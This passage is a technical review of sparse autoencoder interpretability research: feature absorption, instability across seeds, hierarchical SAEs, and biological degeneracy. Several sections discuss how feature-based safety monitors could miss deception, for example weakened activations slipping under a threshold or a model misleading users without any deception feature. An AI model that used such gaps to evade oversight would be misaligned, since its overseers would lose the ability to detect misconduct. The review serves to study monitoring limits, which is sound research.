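### Why training rewards absorption

A small example shows how the sparsity penalty causes this. Let the perpendicular unit vectors $\mathbf{w}_1$ and $\mathbf{w}_2$ be the directions for "starts with S" and "short". The second feature never occurs without the first, so the activation on the word "short" is $\mathbf{w}_1 + \mathbf{w}_2$.

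A dictionary with one feature for each direction needs both at strength 1 to rebuild this activation, which costs 2 in the penalty. Now suppose that a merged feature takes the place of the one for "short". Its direction, scaled to length 1, is $(\mathbf{w}_1 + \mathbf{w}_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and it can rebuild the activation alone:

$$\sqrt{2} \times \frac{\mathbf{w}_1 + \mathbf{w}_2}{\sqrt{2}} = \mathbf{w}_1 + \mathbf{w}_2$$

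The cost is now $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, provided that the general feature stays silent. The encoder can ensure this by measuring $\mathbf{w}_1 - \mathbf{w}_2$, which is 1 when $\mathbf{w}_1$ occurs alone and 0 when both occur. Suppose that $\mathbf{w}_1$ occurs alone on 10% of inputs and both occur on 5%:

| Input | Share of inputs | Cost with separate features | Cost with merged feature |
|---|---|---|---|
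| $\mathbf{w}_1$ alone | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| $\mathbf{w}_1$ and $\mathbf{w}_2$ | 5% | 2 | 1.41 |
| Neither | 85% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.200 | 0.171 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so training will favour the merged feature, which lowers the penalty by about 15%. The language model is the same in both cases. Even if a later layer read "starts with S" in exactly the same way from "short" as from "snake", the merged feature would still have the lower penalty. The penalty can therefore determine how a dictionary groups things, whether or not the model groups them that way.

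Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result for a penalty that ignores the length of the merged direction, so merging reduces the penalty even more. Some SAEs limit how many features can be active instead of using a penalty, but training also favors merging in these SAEs, because the merged version uses one feature where the unmerged version uses two.

Experiments with artificial data agree with the arithmetic. When four properties occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered each of them. When Chanin and colleagues let one property occur only together with another, the SAE absorbed the general property into the specific one, and the general feature did not fire when both were present. When they let the specific property occur without the general one 5% of the time, the general feature did fire when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1. A monitor that flags only very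 strong activations, like the one Anthropic used for Claude Mythos Preview, could miss a feature weakened in this way.

### Is the dictionary wrong, or the category?

To count absorptions, researchers have to know where the general feature should have fired. Chanin and colleagues used spelling, which was a good choice because nobody disputes which words begin with S. Their experiment on "short" also showed that the model was using the "starts with S" component, so in this case the gap in the feature's firing is a fault in the dictionary.

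The answer is less clear for categories such as deception. A deception feature might fire on fraud and forgery but never on flattery. A separate flattery feature may have absorbed the flattery cases. But the model may instead handle flattery as a form of politeness that has little to do with fraud, in which case a deception feature that leaves it out describes the model correctly. Training a probe on examples of all three would not show which explanation is right, because the researchers would have labelled flattery as deception themselves. An experiment like the one on "short" would be more informative. Researchers would delete whatever the flattery feature shares with the deception feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

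*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes labelling as matching two collections of sets. A human concept is the set of inputs it applies to, and a feature is the set of inputs it fires on. The sets in one collection need not match those in the other. A feature that fires on both tigers and cars looks polysemantic to us because we have separate words for them, so whether a feature is polysemantic depends on the vocabulary used to describe it.

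Zhang and colleagues also prove that some mismatches are unavoidable. In a standard SAE, a feature fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can match a human category exactly only if such a boundary separates the category's members from everything else. Requiring several features to fire together allows more complicated shapes, but none with holes or dents. If the activations for some honest statements are surrounded by those for lies, no such combination can pick out all the lies without including those honest statements.

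### Are there basic features?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary could be the correct one. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units do not break down into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity on eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and on two for Gemma 2 2B.

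SAE stitching tests whether a dictionary of features is complete by adding features from a larger dictionary to it. If an added feature improves the reconstruction, it contains information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, it overlaps with features already there and the same information counts twice, so the researchers swap the matching features instead. Trying every combination would take too long, so they used the similarity between directions to sort the features into these two groups. By this criterion, 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, including one that fired on "make sure", were new compared with a dictionary half its size.

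Incompleteness alone is a weak argument against natural units, since an unfinished list of the chemical elements still lists elements. The results on atomicity are a stronger one. Some features in the larger dictionaries each resembled several features in a smaller one, as if they were combinations. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe any coloured shape, but a dictionary with more room can have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". The arithmetic of absorption applies here too, because one merged feature adds $\sqrt{2}$ to the sparsity penalty, while two separate ones add 2.

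To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It had to rebuild each direction from about four of its own 2,304 features. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the original feature out of five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary small dictionary.

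This is good evidence that large dictionaries contain combinations, but it does not show that the parts are the real units. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein feature may contain something they leave out. The meta-SAE, like the SAE it decomposes, also has to use few features at a time, so there is no more reason to think its "German" feature is basic than to think "Einstein" is.

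A model might even use units of both sizes. Suppose that it represents a thousand animals as different mixtures of fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. One part of the model reads the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, and another reads the furriness direction to work out whether an animal might cause an allergy. Either the animal directions or the attribute directions are enough to reconstruct the activations, and adding both in full would double them. A dictionary of animals would make the first part look simple and the second complicated, and a dictionary of attributes would do the reverse. The natural size would then differ between the two parts.

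Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task, just as a doctor and a psychologist might classify memory tasks differently. They are unsure whether canonical units exist. They studied only two language models and none of the very large dictionaries, but their results give little reason to expect size alone to help.

### Building in a hierarchy

Absorption and splitting both involve general and specific features, so some researchers have designed SAEs that keep general features separate from specific ones. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) describes one design, the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. It divides the features into, say, five groups. The first group has to reconstruct the activations on its own, then the first two together, and so on up to all five. If a general feature in the first group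 didn't activate on "short", the first reconstruction would get worse, because that group has no specific feature for "short" to make up for it.

Matryoshka SAEs show less absorption, splitting and combination, but their groups do not always run from what people would call general to what they would call specific. In a sample that Grindrod took from one such SAE, the first group included a feature labelled as responding to error handling in a particular kind of software compilation. The last group, where the most specific features should be, included one for the word "the". The labels came from a language model and may be wrong. The features that help most with reconstruction may also differ from the ones people find most general.

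Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build the hierarchy in more directly. Each specific feature has a parent and can fire only when the parent does. This design rules out absorption between a parent and its own child. However, two features can fire together without being related. One of their features responded to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but also fired weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat". As a result, a feature for those two words fired only when the time feature did. In another SAE, a feature with no clear meaning fired on 20% of tokens and so looked like the parent of many others.

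They therefore add a second condition. They train a probe to recognize the inputs on which the child fires, and take the probe's direction $\mathbf{d}^*$ as the true direction of the child concept. The score for a pair is

$$\min(\mathbf{d}^* \cdot \mathbf{d}_{\text{child}},\ \mathbf{d}^* \cdot \mathbf{d}_{\text{parent}})$$

The score is high only if both features point towards the child concept. The political feature scored much lower than two others that really were about time. On GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and Tree SAEs had more pairs that met both conditions. However, many Tree SAE features never fired, and some pairs still failed the second condition.

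The Tree SAE's success on this measure is partly built in, because Cao and colleagues designed the training to produce pairs that satisfy their own definition. Their definition allows a feature several parents, but the Tree SAE gives each feature at most one. Many concepts belong under more than one parent. A white lie, for example, is both a deception and a kindness, and if a model groups it with both, a tree will hide one of the connections. Hierarchical SAEs repair absorption by assuming that the model's concepts form levels, which may be true of first letters but less so of social behaviour.

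### Cutting up a curve

Colours and temperatures vary continuously, so any division into separate concepts is somewhat arbitrary. Language models seem to represent some such properties continuously too. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved structures in the activations of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B for colours, ages, temperatures and days of the week. The days formed a cycle, and colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface that reflected hue and lightness. When the researchers steered the model gradually from the average activation for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, its predictions changed smoothly, so its output depends on positions along the curve between the named days as well as on the days themselves.

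An SAE can represent a curve with a few features that all stay active and together give the position, or with many features that each fire on one stretch. The sparsity penalty can favour the second solution. Take a circle of radius 1 and a dictionary of *n* evenly spaced directions, and rebuild each point exactly from the two nearest ones. The most expensive points are those halfway between two directions, and they cost

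$$\frac{1}{\cos(180°/n)}$$

With 4 features this is $\sqrt{2}$, the same as for "short". With 8 it is 1.08, and with 24 it is 1.01. Adding features always lowers it, though by less each time, so the circle doesn't determine a right number of features.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features on a circle. The SAEs with more features divided the circle into finer arcs, and the loss continued to fall slightly. Michaud et al. worried that common curves could use up features that would otherwise represent rarer things. In one simulation, a single very common curve used up so many features that a dictionary of 100 million represented only 3 million different things.

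They do not know whether real SAEs behave this way. On artificial data in which the distance from the centre also varied, their SAEs soon stopped dividing the curve, and real activations may resemble that data more closely. Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture in practice. Some features were confined to one stretch of a curve, while others overlapped or were redundant. They call this dilution, and suggest that different but equally good ways of dividing a curve may help explain why repeated training runs give different features.

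A label for one stretch of a curve can still be accurate. A feature labelled "orange" may fire only on orange things, even though the model has no boundary between orange and red. It would be a mistake to infer such a boundary from the feature. Bhalla and colleagues therefore propose interpreting groups of features. Their method looks for features that fire together more or less often than chance would predict, and it recovered some of the curves they already knew about. The same problem could arise with words for mental states. If a model represented degrees of certainty along a curve, an SAE could produce separate features for "doubt", "suspicion" and "confidence" without the model having three separate states.

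### The strong feature hypothesis

Even if SAEs have these limitations, a model might still have natural units that a better method could find. In 2024 the interpretability researcher Lewis Smith questioned the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that a model's whole computation works with directions, each standing for one concept that people can understand in isolation. If the hypothesis is true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the model completely, and safety researchers could search it for dangerous entries. Smith accepted the weaker claim that models represent many things as directions, for which there is good evidence.

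One doubt is about what counts as one concept. "Dog" seems simple, but so does "greyhound", and it is unclear whether a model should have a feature for either or both. Making the dictionary larger does not resolve this. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one feature for every training example, which would be as sparse as possible but explain nothing.

Some units may also have no meaning that people could find by looking at text. Computer programs often use a counter to track how many times they have repeated a step, but nothing in the program's input or output corresponds to that counter. If a language model had a direction like this, the usual labelling methods would find no pattern in the passages that activate it, and researchers might discard it as meaningless.

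The most serious doubt for safety is that a model may not represent everything it does. A chess program may choose one move over another because it has searched thousands of continuations. It stores the choice, but it need not have any component that represents the reason. Similarly, many processes in a model could combine to mislead users without any of them representing deception, and then even a complete catalogue of features would have no entry for deception.

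These are possibilities, not findings about any particular model. They matter more for some uses of features than for others. Finding one feature that reveals misconduct is useful even if the strong hypothesis is false, but concluding that a model is safe because its catalogue of features contains nothing alarming requires the hypothesis, or something close to it, to be true.

### Features and the meanings of words

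The size of features also bears on an old dispute in the philosophy of language. According to holism about meaning, a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this view, since they represent words as points in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together. SAE features suggest an alternative, that a word's meaning is a combination of basic parts. The meaning of "king", for example, might be made up of *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*.

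Grindrod argues that features are poor candidates for the parts of a meaning. Features can be added together to rebuild an activation, but this does not show that they play that role. Suppose someone prints each English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts every sheet into ten strips. Many strips could be reused to form different words, but they would have nothing to do with what the words mean. Features are more promising than the strips because people can often interpret them, so Grindrod also looks at what features respond to.

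His main example is the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. In a small model, only four features were noticeably active on it. One was for forms of "grow", and the others were for words ending in "-ing", words that lead up to "me" or "myself", and verbs involving the body. The last three carry some information about the word's role in the sentence, but the "grow" feature supplies nearly all of its meaning, so the features barely break that meaning down. Larger dictionaries make this worse, because their features are more specific, whereas basic parts should be general. A dictionary with millions of features has more entries than the vocabulary it is supposed to explain. Absorption also adds odd concepts such as "women's names except Lily".

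Grindrod concludes that features belong alongside words in the network of meanings rather than underneath it. His conclusion removes an objection to holism but does not prove holism, and it could change if SAEs with more basic features appear. He does not rely on Leask and colleagues' results, which he considers preliminary.

The conclusion holds only if features are countable. Grindrod's holism needs a network of separate items with relations between them, but in a continuous space there is always another direction between any two. He answers that most of these directions mean nothing. Nobody would expect a meaningful concept halfway between salt and air conditioning. That seems right for unrelated topics, but less so for colours or temperatures, where every point between two named values is another possible value. Grindrod allows for some continuous meanings, such as "tall", and the curves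 in Llama suggest there may be many more.

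## Do features belong to the model or to the dictionary?

Even when the dictionary's size is fixed, its features depend partly on chance. An SAE starts training from random numbers generated from a value called the seed. If the features were parts of the language model, training runs with different seeds should end with the same features.

### Matching features between runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of the small model Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 features and processed the same eight billion tokens in the same order, and they differed only in their random seed.

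The features of an SAE come in no particular order, so feature 500 in one dictionary may correspond to feature 9,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose matched the features one-to-one with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. They made one pairing from the encoder directions, which determine when features fire, and another from the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosines were at least 0.7.

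By this standard, the two runs shared 42% of their features. The figure was about 30% for a dictionary of 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of the features in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that this share would level off above zero.

Some of the unmatched features had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 in a detection test. Its nearest available partner in the other run responded to single characters inside longer words. So if one dictionary has no feature for a concept, a dictionary from another run might still have one.

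Agreement between published dictionaries can also be misleading. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope had started from the same seed, so similarities between those SAEs may partly result from the shared seed.

### How agreement depends on the SAE

The 30% figure depends on how the SAEs are built and trained. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement in larger dictionaries and more after longer training. Agreement was also higher among SAEs with a sparsity penalty than among TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features on each token.

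Song, Muhamed and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, are more optimistic. They measure the average similarity of all *n* pairs under the best one-to-one pairing $M$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\max_M \sum_{(i,j)\in M} \frac{|\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}'_j|}{\lVert \mathbf{d}_i\rVert\,\lVert \mathbf{d}'_j\rVert}$$

For TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M, this average was 0.80. SAEs with a penalty scored lower, which reverses Paulo and Belrose's ranking. The two measures are different, so an average of 0.80 can include many pairs below 0.7. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the most agreement. Many features in their penalty SAEs almost never fired, which lowered the average.

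A feature's similarity to its partner depends strongly on how often it fires. In the TopK SAEs, features that fired fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent ones.

The features an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations from Gemma 2 2B. For one variant of TopK, the share of features that matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million activations to 29% with 50 million. For SAEs with a penalty, it rose from 28% to 47%. Yet even the SAEs trained on 5 million activations reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct activations almost equally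 well with mostly different features.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, the features of two such SAEs will converge under certain conditions, including that all the best possible dictionaries contain the same features. The proof can't show that a model has a unique set of features, because it assumes that one exists.

### Unstable features in stable subspaces

When a feature fails to recur, the second dictionary may not include what the feature represents, or it may represent the same thing with different directions. To find out which, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on a middle layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a feature with a similar decoder direction (again, a cosine of at least 0.7). On average, a feature recurred in about 75%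 of them.

They called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. They also compared several types of SAE, including JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold for firing, and hierarchical TopK, which trains one dictionary to work with several limits on the number of active features.

| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
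|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The SAEs that reconstructed best were the least stable, but reconstruction accuracy does not explain all of the difference in stability. A penalty SAE with 91 active features and a TopK SAE with 32 both explained about 86% of the variance, yet 76% of the penalty SAE's features were stable, compared with 62% of the TopK SAE's. More training did not eliminate the instability. In the main TopK setting, about 8% of features were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

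The unstable features mattered less to the model's output. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effects of removing each kind, taking out four unstable features for every stable one because the unstable ones fired less often. Removing the unstable features still did less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions. The unstable features' labels were also more often about spelling. One unstable feature responded to words beginning with "Tor", while a stable one responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose.

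However, the unstable features together covered much the same subspace in every run, so they were not just noise. A subspace is the set of all points reachable by combining certain directions, such as a plane in three-dimensional space.

A small example shows how features can change while their subspace stays the same. Suppose that some activations are spread evenly around a circle in a plane, and that a dictionary describes them with three directions at 0°, 120° and 240°. Any point in the plane is a sum of at most two of these directions with positive strengths. If we turn the whole SAE by 60°, its directions lie at 60°, 180° and 300°, and it has exactly the same training loss. But each new direction is 60° from the nearest old one, so their cosine is

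$$\cos 60° = 0.5$$

This is below 0.7, so no feature counts as recurring, even though both dictionaries describe the same plane equally well. Training could produce either one, depending on the seed.

Gerasimov and colleagues produced this effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the true features pointed in unrelated directions, and 20 others lay in one plane. Learned features for the 80 recurred almost every time, while those for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time.

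In GPT-2, the main directions among one run's unstable features also described other runs' unstable features well. A classifier trained to recognize unstable features by their directions in one run worked about equally well on another. This supports the idea that different runs divide a common region in different ways. But the region is much larger than a plane. By the researchers' measure, the unstable features took up about 59–65% of the 768 available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable ones. Even a random direction would have, on average, 59% of its squared length in a fixed subspace with 59% of the dimensions, so some overlap between runs is unsurprising. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that they have not shown that every unstable feature comes from runs dividing a common region differently.

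### Making runs agree

Researchers can also change the training so that more features recur. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the size of the SAE's own weights to the loss:

$$\lambda_w\left(\lVert \mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\rVert^2 + \lVert \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\rVert^2\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}$ and $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ contain the encoder and decoder directions. The decoder directions always had length 1, so in practice the penalty affected only the encoder. In TopK SAEs for Pythia 70M, the share of working features common to different seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

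Most of this increase came from having fewer features. At the setting Jedryszek and Crook examined most closely, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 features working. The number of shared features roughly doubled, from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699), while the percentage rose more than tenfold. They suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn much the same ones, but they did not test this.

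Steering worked somewhat better with the surviving features, having the expected effect in 13.0% of trials instead of 6.3%. These figures exclude features for which the labelling model gave no valid explanation, including 115 of the 300 sampled from the penalized SAE. Average label scores did not change.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead collected features from many runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. A more stable dictionary can therefore be almost as accurate, though building one this way requires training several SAEs first.

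### Features of a network that has learned nothing

Readable features can also come from the text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, and on the original models before any training. A language model then wrote and tested labels for 100 features from each SAE.

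In the largest model, the trained and random versions had overlapping fuzzing scores and similar detection scores. Reconstruction measures were also similar in many cases. The gap in label scores was clearer in the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token, so a repeated word got different numbers each time. Label scores fell to about chance.

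One feature from an untrained network had a label about "papers" as written documents, such as academic papers and court records. Its strongest examples included an advertisement for proofreading services, but also a passage about abrasive papers for sanding. The feature was responding to the word "papers". The label sounded like a concept because the labelling model relied on text written by people, who usually use the word for documents.

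An untrained network can have such features because it still receives the same numbers each time a word appears. Suppose that the input is a combination of a few directions, $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}$, where most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are zero. Multiplying it by a matrix of random weights $\mathbf{W}$ gives

$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\mathbf{z}$$

The directions change, but the sparse strengths $\mathbf{z}$ do not. An SAE may therefore find these strengths even though the network has computed nothing useful. Real networks also have nonlinear steps. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks can preserve this sparse structure or even increase it, but they leave open which effect explains their results.

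Trained and random networks did differ in later layers, where features in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random networks mostly still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude that high average label scores are not enough to show that features reflect learned computation, and recommend that researchers routinely compare these scores with scores from random networks. They do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models.

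Recurrence across runs separated trained models from random ones better than label scores did. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, few features recurred, although their labels could still score well. One possible reason is that each dictionary had only 16,384 features for GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, so different runs may have learned features for different tokens.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and instead restricted the SAE, forcing each decoder direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The restricted SAEs averaged 0.87 on label scores, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and scored 0.73 on a test of editing facts in the model, compared with 0.72. Their features were not purely random, because a cosine of 0.8 still leaves up to 36% of a direction's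 squared length free to change. Fixing the directions completely reduced the variance explained by one type of SAE from 85% to 58%. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that ordinary training also leaves many directions near their starting points. If so, this would help explain why different seeds give different features.

### What recurrence can prove

A feature that recurs with many seeds does not depend on one starting point, but it could still result from the text or the training loss, which are the same in runs that differ only in their seeds. For example, the sparsity penalty favours merging "starts with S" with "short" whatever the seed, so the resulting gap in the general "starts with S" feature could appear in every run. To test for such effects, researchers would have to vary the text and the type of SAE as well as the seed.

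Recurrence does not show that the label is right either. Song and colleagues had a language model rate how similar the labels of paired features were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with very similar directions averaged 8.3, and the least similar pairs averaged 1.7. This shows that similar features get similar labels, but the labelling model could make the same mistake each time. For example, a hundred runs could all produce a feature that activates on stories about deception and is labelled "deception", but does not activate when the model itself deceives someone.

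A feature that doesn't recur across runs may still be one of several valid descriptions of something in the model. In one of Song and colleagues' artificial tests, dictionaries with 160 features matched the 80 true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but matched each other at only 0.77. Because the dictionaries had more features than they needed, different runs could represent the same true feature in different but equally good ways. In that case, a claim about the subspace could be right even though a claim that the model uses one particular direction would be wrong.

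This matters for safety because a feature for some rare kind of misconduct might seldom fire on ordinary web text. Rare features recur less often, so discarding every unstable feature could remove such a feature. But most of the unstable GPT-2 features that had good labels seemed to respond to spelling or other surface patterns. An unstable feature labelled "deception" would therefore need more checking than a stable one, starting with whether it responds to anything more than a few words.

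## Can different mechanisms produce the same behaviour?

Different dictionaries can describe the same network in different ways. Two networks, or two brains, can also produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms. A word for that behaviour would then not name any one mechanism, and findings about the mechanism in one system might not hold in another.

### Degeneracy

Biologists call it degeneracy when structurally different parts or arrangements perform the same function. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in 2001 that it occurs throughout biology. The classic example, according to *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, is the genetic code, in which different sequences of DNA letters can stand for the same amino acid.

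*Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* distinguishes degeneracy, in which different parts can do the same job, from redundancy, in which the parts are identical. A plane with two identical engines has redundancy, while a car that the driver can stop with either the brakes or the engine has degeneracy. The converse of degeneracy is one part that serves several functions, as in neural reuse.

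### The lobster's stomach

A small group of neurons controls part of a lobster's stomach by firing in a repeating pattern called the pyloric rhythm. A pacemaker group fires first, then a neuron called LP, then a group called PY. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) wanted to know how precisely the circuit's settings had to be tuned to produce this rhythm.

They simulated the circuit with three model neurons and seven connections. There were five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. Four of the connections could have five strengths and the other three could have six, ranging from zero to strong enough to control the receiving neuron almost completely. Every combination together came to

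$$(5 \times 5 \times 6) \times 5^4 \times 6^3 = 20{,}250{,}000$$

circuits. About 20% of them fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then took 15 measurements of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, and kept only the circuits that fell within the normal range of 99 real lobsters on all of them. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2%. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven connections took every strength from zero to the maximum.

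The exception was the connection from LP to PY, which was very weak in 99.9% of the successful circuits and is also weak in real lobsters. The speed of the rhythm also depended on which pacemaker the circuit had. So the behaviour constrained the mechanism, but only in a few places.

These were simulations, and Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned in *Models Wagging the Dog* whether a database of models can show how much real circuits vary. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* provides some support from animals, reporting recordings of the same rhythm in animals whose circuits differed. One could also object that most of the simulated circuits are a single mechanism with different settings. That is fair at the level of the wiring diagram, but predicting the effects of damage requires knowing the settings, because cutting a connection can't affect a circuit in which its strength was already zero.

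General statements about such circuits are still possible. A later study, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, started from 100 different settings with similar output. It found that the rhythm withstood changes to the connections between neurons better than changes to the neurons themselves.

### Silencing and destroying the same brain area

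Researchers often test whether part of a brain or neural network matters to a behaviour by switching it off and seeing what changes. In work on neural networks, this is called ablation. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) found that in brains, the result can depend on how the part is switched off.

Otchy and colleagues studied the courtship song of zebra finches. A brain area called HVC is thought to generate the timing of the song, and a neighbouring area, Nif, sends it excitatory input. When they destroyed Nif in five birds, the birds started singing again two days later, and their songs were much the same as before. But when they silenced Nif with a drug, also in five birds, the song broke down into something like the babbling of a young bird. The same dose given just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no such effect, so the drug was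 probably not acting on HVC directly.

Taken alone, the silencing experiment might suggest that Nif produces the song, and the lesion experiment that it has no part in singing. To explain the difference, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. In the four birds with successful lesions, HVC activity dropped at once and some of the first songs were badly degraded. By the second day the song was back to normal, and HVC activity also returned to its old pattern. In a simulation, this recovery occurred if HVC neurons adjusted to the lost input by becoming easier to excite.

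Otchy and colleagues call Nif's role in singing permissive. HVC normally needs input from Nif to work properly, but the input contains no essential information about the song. An area that supplied such information would have an instructive role. The case shows that switching off one part can disrupt a behaviour that another part produces. It is not strictly a case of degeneracy, because no second mechanism took over from HVC.

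HVC's role may be less fixed than this suggests. Torok's *Resilience of A Learned Motor Behavior After Chronic Disruption of Inhibitory Circuits* describes birds whose song deteriorated after lasting disruption of HVC and then recovered over more than 70 days.

Otchy and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing the motor cortex disrupted the skill. They later destroyed the area in one of these rats, and ten days afterwards the skill was intact. Stimulating the motor cortex also disrupted the skill, even when the stimulation was too weak to make a resting rat move. The neuroscientist Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of this kind of stimulation, told Reardon (2015), in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, that the results did not surprise him because any one manipulation may reveal only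 part of the picture.

Ablating a feature in a language model is more like silencing Nif than destroying it. The model's weights stay the same, so later layers can't adapt, and they may receive activations unlike any they met in training. If the output gets worse, that may be because the later layers can't handle the unfamiliar input. Training the model a little more with the feature removed would be the closest equivalent to waiting for the bird to recover.

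### Clock and pizza

Small networks that do arithmetic offer a cleaner test of whether different algorithms can produce the same behaviour. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Researchers found a network that solved this task by placing each number at an angle on a circle, adding the two angles and reading off the result.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping around at 59. They named the earlier method the clock algorithm and a second one pizza. Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two being added. It divides the circle into slices, like a pizza, and the slice containing the midpoint determines the answer. On a 12-hour dial, for example, the midpoint between 9 and 11 lies in the direction of 10. Doubling 10 gives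 20, or 8 o'clock, which is the right answer.

The pizza algorithm has a weakness. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the dial, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. More generally, let $a$ and $b$ be the two inputs, $c$ a possible answer, and $w$ the angle between neighbouring numbers. The scores that the two algorithms give to $c$ are

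$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Both scores are highest for the correct answer, but the pizza score has an extra factor that depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. If the 59 numbers are in order around the circle, this factor falls from 1 when the inputs are equal to about 0.03 when they are nearly opposite. Networks make up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

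Zhong and colleagues used the extra factor to tell the algorithms apart. Their measure, distance irrelevance, is near 0 if the score for the correct answer depends only on the distance between the inputs, and near 1 if the distance makes no difference. Of two networks that both added perfectly, one scored 0.17, which suggests the pizza algorithm, and the other scored 0.85, which suggests the clock algorithm.

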